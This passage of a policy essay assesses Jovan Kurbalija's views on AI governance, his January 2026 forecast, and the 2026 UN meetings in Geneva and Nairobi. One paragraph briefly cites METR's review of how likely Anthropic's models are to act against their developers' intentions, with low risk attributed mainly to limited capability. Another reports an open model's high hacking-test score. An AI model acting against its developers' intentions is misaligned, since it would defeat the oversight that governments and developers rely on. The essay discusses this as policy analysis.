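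Kurbalija accepted that the law should deal with bias that insults people's dignity or threatens communities. But he called the wider "obsession" with cleaning bias "very dangerous", because everyone's views come from a culture, an age and a personal history. Kakkar did not dispute that people are biased, but she was concerned that many AI systems cannot explain their decisions, whereas courts and other institutions have ways to make people disclose their reasoning and to let others challenge it. A speaker from R3D, a Mexican digital-rights group, objected more strongly, saying that racism and misogyny already affect who gets basic services and whom the police treat as a suspect.

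Their objections are stronger than his point, because a biased model can make the same mistake in thousands of offices at once, while a biased official affects only the people who come to one office.

His other proposal was to set standards for weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers, so that people could move their knowledge between AI platforms. A Spanish youth delegate had asked whether separate national AI rules would lead to fragmentation. Kurbalija replied that AI adapted to India, Norway or South Africa is "basically fine". He was more worried about users getting stuck with one company, as they did on social media, where people who leave cannot take their contacts with them.

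The aim is good, and governments in Geneva had already called for open and interoperable standards. But weights are an awkward place to start, because they normally work only with the model design they were trained for, and it is hard to separate the part that holds one organisation's knowledge. Rules on exporting documents, chat histories and the examples used to customise a model would probably help users more. By January Kurbalija had widened the idea to include data and "knowledge graphs", which are structured maps of facts and how they relate.

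### Claybaugh and Kakkar on risk and regulation

Claybaugh thought the international debate had focused too much on danger. She said there was "no lack of governance" and that Meta had its own framework for assessing catastrophic risks. But people did not agree on what the risks were or how to measure them, and she suggested that the EU had regulated before the science was ready. She wanted governments to discuss opportunity as well, and to check whether existing laws on copyright, privacy and misinformation were adequate before regulating the technology itself.

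Kakkar called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false sense of dichotomy". She argued that if nobody understands the risks, that is a reason to start measuring them with impact assessments, audits and supervised trials, which need not be burdensome. She agreed that existing laws help but warned that they can fall short, as competition law did with platforms that charge users nothing and grow stronger with every new member. She added that few people had foreseen what social media would do to children. She also doubted that companies would regulate themselves well, since they often do not disclose harms they know about.

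The two were closer than this suggests. Asked about the false dichotomy, Claybaugh said she agreed, and she later called documented, externally checked risk assessments a "proven and durable" form of governance. Canela suggested that companies need not accept anyone's list of risks as long as they publish how they assess them. Claybaugh's reservation was about open models. After Meta tests and releases a model, other people add their own data and build products with it, and she said Meta "can't see that."

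Her answer complicates the simple rule of responsibility that Kurbalija had just proposed. He cited Hammurabi's code, under which a builder answered for a house that collapsed. He said that if DiploFoundation's AI wrongly reported a panellist's words, he would be responsible, because nobody had forced him to build it. He argued that anyone who develops an AI system and makes it available should be similarly liable. This went further than his January 2025 position, which put responsibility mainly on whoever uses AI. But bottom-up AI often depends on open models from companies like Meta. A company that is liable for everything others build with its models may stop releasing them, but exempting it entirely would leave small institutions with risks they cannot inspect. Kurbalija admitted there were "nuances" but did not say how he would divide the responsibility.

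He agreed with Claybaugh that existing instruments could solve many problems, and he too thought the EU had moved "probably too far", mentioning its use of computing power to identify high-risk models. He was closer to Kakkar on developers' accountability and the danger of concentrated power. He also refined his earlier view that governments need not choose between multilateral and multistakeholder methods, saying that they sometimes must and should then be open about the trade-off.

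Kakkar wanted a stronger IGF whose discussions would feed into the UN's follow-up to WSIS. The only body Kurbalija praised was the Council of Europe, because it combines an AI convention, a human rights court and a cybercrime treaty. This fits his preference for existing bodies, but most governments are not members of the Council.

### The commodity and plateau claims in 2026

Later evidence supports the commodity claim. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also became much stronger. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best of them in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Institutions that want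 to run their own AI have better and cheaper choices than when Kurbalija spoke in Norway, although the largest open models may still need more hardware than a small organisation can afford.

Later results have contradicted his other technical claim. In the January 2026 forecast, he said that language models had hit a plateau (the transcript has "platform") and that more chips would not bring better answers: "It's not getting substantively better". Two months later the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test. People could solve every task, but the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In October, OpenAI had also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems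 computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson discussed the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from extra chips rather than better methods, so his narrower point about hardware could still be partly right. But his broader claim, that the models had stopped getting substantively better, was wrong within the year.

This affects how Kurbalija ranks risks. Digital Watch's *AI governance through the lens of magical realism* summarises him as urging regulators to resist "speculative fears", but his own words in January were more careful. He said he did not know whether AI posed an extinction risk and wanted to keep it "on the radar", but thought governments should deal first with students who no longer learn to think critically, lost jobs, and the power of the people who own AI.

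Kurbalija did not say that this order of priorities depended on AI progress levelling off. Present harms are worth acting on either way, but the case for leaving frontier risk in the background does depend, at least in part, on a plateau. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models going against their developers' intentions was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and not because of the company's safeguards. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, rapid improvement is a reason to give that risk higher priority.

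Cheap AI does not solve the problem either. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model scored 81% on a hacking test, against 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Anyone could download it less than two weeks after its release. The spread of AI, which Kurbalija treated as a reason to worry less about a few powerful laboratories, can also put abilities that only those laboratories had a year earlier on anybody's server.

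## His January 2026 forecast and what the UN meetings of that year delivered

On 8 January 2026, three weeks after the WSIS+20 review ended, Kurbalija gave his annual forecast in an online seminar. When the moderator turned to governance, Kurbalija said he could spend hours on the IGF and the outcome of the World Summit, but he thought people in his field were like someone with a hammer, to whom everything looks like a nail. He asked the more basic question of whether members of parliament at home and diplomats abroad can protect people's digital interests. He said they are becoming less able to, according to the transcript that Digital Watch published.

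### The YouTube channel in Serbia

His example was a man in Serbia who had built a business on YouTube and then lost his channel. YouTube ignored him and his government could not help. Kurbalija thought any government except those of the United States and China would have been just as powerless.

He did not say why YouTube removed the channel, so the company may have had good reason. The owner would still have needed somebody to hear his side, because a private decision had cost him his income. Later in the session, Kurbalija described this as a broken social contract. Citizens pay taxes and some do military service, and in return the state is supposed to protect their lives and interests. He said governments cannot do this in the digital world.

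He probably overstated how powerless other governments are. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account, to handle complaints, and to engage with certified dispute-settlement bodies. Serbia is not an EU member, so the act would not have helped this man. The EU can impose these duties largely because companies do not want to lose its market, and Serbia has no comparable leverage. His example therefore supports a claim about small states better than one about every government except those of the United States and China.

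Kurbalija saw some good news in multistakeholder participation, which he said "at least notionally preserved" inclusive governance. "Notionally" was a fair qualifier, since governments had excluded even silent observers from the last WSIS+20 talks a month earlier. But he expected little from the year ahead: "We'll have many events, discussions, but ultimately we won't be advancing." The UN Development Programme's *Digital Development in 2026* was more hopeful and forecast "a number of promising policy moments".

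A participant asked whether the many AI summits were just talking shops. Kurbalija said he avoids the big ones because speakers keep repeating the same words about ethics and bias. He asks whether a summit helps protect people's lives, dignity and potential, and whether it helps governments defend their citizens' interests abroad, and he said the answer is rarely yes. For Geneva he suggested apprenticeships in AI for diplomats and UN staff, a role for international organisations in verifying information, and more work on technical standards, none of which would need another forum.

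### Fragmentation and duplication

Kurbalija also warned of digital fragmentation. He said the internet is still one network at the technical level, and people can send emails and reach websites across borders. But social media, other services and the rules on content are dividing around the United States and China. He was unsure whether the European Union would become a third centre, and pointed to its attempt to gain independence through open-source AI.

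Even the internet's technical unity is vulnerable, because ICANN is a Californian organisation and so an American court could order it to remove a domain name. Kurbalija said it was no longer unthinkable that a whole country might disappear from the domain name system. He did not expect this to happen, because it would also hurt American interests.

Unlike the duplication of forums, which uses up policymakers' time and money, fragmentation affects which services people can use and which rules protect them. If governments merged every UN digital forum, users in China and the United States would still have different platforms and laws.

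Kurbalija accepts some division of this kind. In the same forecast he defended Germany's right to restrict Nazi material and said technology companies should adapt to the laws of the countries where they operate. He did not discuss the tension this creates. The Serbian business owner would most likely get a remedy from national or regional law, but every country that writes its own law adds to the differences between markets, so some fragmentation results from representatives doing what Kurbalija wants them to do.

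The diplomacy of 2026 mostly went the way he expected. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* has its main finding in the title. At one of those summits, hosted by France, the child safety commitments included moving from isolated national rules towards a harmonised framework, but only among advanced economies. That could reduce differences within one group of countries without narrowing the gap between groups. This evidence is about politics, however, and does not measure how far the services themselves have split.

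### A crowded week in Geneva

The main test of his governance forecast came in July, when Geneva hosted three large meetings in the same week. The Internet Governance Forum follows in Nairobi in December.

| Meeting | Dates in 2026 | Who takes part | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 6–7 July | Governments, companies, civil society, academics | Co-chairs' summary with four areas of agreement |
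| WSIS Forum | 6–10 July | Ministers, regulators, companies, human rights groups, community networks | Discussion of the action lines; roadmaps due in 2027 |
| AI for Good Global Summit | 7–10 July | Companies and other organisations; most visitors paid | Technology displays; first meeting of a new AI for Good Global Commission |
| Internet Governance Forum | 14–18 December | Over 9,000 people expected | Still to come |

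The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue after months of consultation. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. The United States stayed outside the meeting or at its margins, which Aneja and Gupta consider a serious gap given its influence over the AI industry.

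Published attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. According to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The numbers may differ because some include people who registered or joined online. Even by the lowest count, far more countries took part than in the G7's work on AI.

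WACC, a Christian organisation that campaigns for communication rights, sent a delegation. WACC's *3 conferences, 3 contrasts* describes the two days as a series of speeches, often alternating between state representatives and civil society, with almost no exchange with those who hold power.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

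- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build skills as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, and closing them needs investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

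Few people would object to any of this, but the third point obscures a disagreement among delegations. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) found no reference to human rights in the statement submitted by the Group of 77 and China, or in those from Japan and Türkiye, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The paper argued that access to AI was the one recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

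The Dialogue produced a summary that the co-chairs wrote themselves and that no government had to accept, which was much less than some people had hoped for. In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a global roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate and implement. In April, the Dialogue's Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, described its aim as "tangible outcomes", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, has a mandate to go further.

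### The Scientific Panel's report

The Scientific Panel on AI gave the Dialogue something more substantial, a preliminary report that its members wrote in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). According to IISD's summary, they warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. They also described major gains in science, health and education alongside growing abuse, especially of women, girls and journalists.

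Because the report needed consensus, its conclusions are probably cautious. Co-chair Maria Ressa told the meeting that consensus moves people to the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

In January, governments had no assessment of AI from a UN panel with members from every region, and by July they had one. This is the best evidence against Kurbalija's prediction that nothing would advance. But he had asked whether governance helps a citizen, a company or a community with a digital problem, and a report helps them only if somebody acts on it.

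Aneja and Gupta also complain that neither the panel nor the Dialogue said clearly enough who was responsible for the harms they discussed. They hold responsible the companies that build the most powerful systems and the governments that promote or misuse them. They add that the Dialogue largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. Its non-military mandate explains the omission of warfare, but the omission of domestic surveillance is harder to excuse.

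### WSIS in the shade

The Dialogue and the WSIS Forum were deliberately scheduled for the same week. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar expected them to share a venue as well, and hoped that people working on AI would learn from two decades of internet governance. Kakkar is the researcher who had debated Kurbalija in Norway.

The WSIS Forum spent its first two days at ITU's headquarters in Geneva. The Dialogue took place on the same two days at Palexpo, the city's main conference centre, so anyone who wanted to follow both had to choose one or travel back and forth. The Forum moved to Palexpo only after the Dialogue had ended.

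WACC's delegates thought the arrangement made WSIS look like "the poor relation of digital governance". The Internet Society's Carl Gahnberg (2026), in *The Need to Reimagine the WSIS Forum*, likewise wrote that it seemed to have "taken a back seat". Both organisations value the WSIS process, so they had reason to notice a slight, but their accounts agree on the split venue and the crowded programme. WACC still found the Forum the most inclusive of the three meetings, and the one where people showed cooperation instead of calling for it.

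Holding the meetings together probably saved some delegations a second trip, but it did little to reduce the overlap, since each kept its own agenda, organisers and results. A mission of three diplomats may find three meetings in one week harder to cover than three spread over a year.

AI for Good added to the confusion. ITU and its partners call it the UN's leading platform on AI, so WACC wondered how it relates to the Dialogue that governments had just created. AI for Good also gained its own commission during the same week.

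Kurbalija's forecast of many events was plainly right, and some took place outside Geneva. At an ITU policy forum in Nassau, participants adopted five non-binding opinions, according to Telecompaper's *ITU outlines digital policy priorities at Nassau forum* (2026). In November, 179 states at ITU's main conference agreed on priorities that include AI, as Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. Unlike the Dialogue's summary, that agreement determines a work programme, though only ITU's. Switzerland will hold the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the Dialogue's second session, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

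### Carrying out the WSIS+20 resolution

Progress on the resolution itself has been slow, partly because the action-line roadmaps are not due until 2027. Gahnberg wants their indicators to count people connected or infrastructure built, "not simply workshops held". The Internet Society has drafted an example for internet exchange points, where networks connect and exchange traffic.

Gahnberg's proposal comes close to Kurbalija's own test because it would judge WSIS by what changes for people. It would also require reorganising the WSIS Forum, where sessions on the action lines now get short slots and compete with many parallel events. Gahnberg would hold fewer workshops and have ministers respond to the gaps that the action-line sessions reveal.

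David Souter, who advised on the drafting of the resolution, calls the text largely rhetorical and aspirational in APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, but says it was what governments could agree on. He notes that many governments, especially in developing countries, have found the WSIS framework useful for organising their own digital policies. Kurbalija's YouTube example leaves out this benefit, since a framework may help a ministry write better rules even if no citizen has heard of it. But Souter also thinks WSIS is no longer the single reference point it once was, and that keeping a twenty-year-old structure has obvious limits when the technology has changed so much.

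In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) warns that a little-noticed procedural decision about the scope of the Compact's 2027 review could settle much of the UN's future role in technology. He thinks the decision may come before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January, in which case countries that can't follow every process could miss the most important one.

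### Nairobi

The IGF will hold its first annual meeting as a permanent UN forum in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December. AI will be a central subject there too, since the theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility". The organisers expect participants from more than 165 countries, according to APC (2026). APC values the forum as one of the few places where people openly discuss internet shutdowns, censorship and the lack of corporate accountability.

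The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 Schedule* (2026), published on 5 December, lists 359 sessions in 14 rooms, or about 70 a day. The number shows how much demand there is for an open forum, but it doesn't measure results. CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF* argues that the forum has secured its place and now needs to show relevance and impact.

### Evidence and norms without remedies

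Defenders of these meetings can reply that Kurbalija judged them by the wrong standard, since nobody designed the IGF or the Dialogue to restore a YouTube channel. Pielemeier and colleagues think WSIS succeeded partly because governments did not try to write a global treaty or centralise rule-making. The lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk! see the Dialogue as a place to compare and contest different countries' approaches, and perhaps make them compatible. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) adds that the UN can bring in all countries on formally equal terms, though this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

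The reply is right about what the forums are for. It also shows a weakness in the forecast, because it was fairly safe to predict that non-binding meetings would produce no remedies within a year. Discussion can also lead to practical work. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, 180 people met at a side event where the UN human rights office and BSR, a sustainable-business organisation, launched a project on building human rights checks into the design of AI products. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes the launch. If companies adopt such checks, fewer people should need a remedy.

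But Kurbalija asked whether the whole effort, from national parliaments to the UN, helps people with their digital problems, not whether the IGF could act as a court. The reply holds only if the evidence and norms eventually reach somebody with the power to act. Pielemeier and colleagues concede that critics have long faulted WSIS for a lack of tangible outcomes. Aneja and Gupta go further, arguing that more discussion is no longer the main need because researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms. They want the Dialogue to help regulators with practical tools such as disclosure requirements and incident reporting.

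The help desk Kurbalija once proposed for the IGF would have been a modest step in that direction. It could have put the government of the man in Serbia in touch with people who knew how other countries handle complaints like his, but it could not have forced YouTube to answer him.
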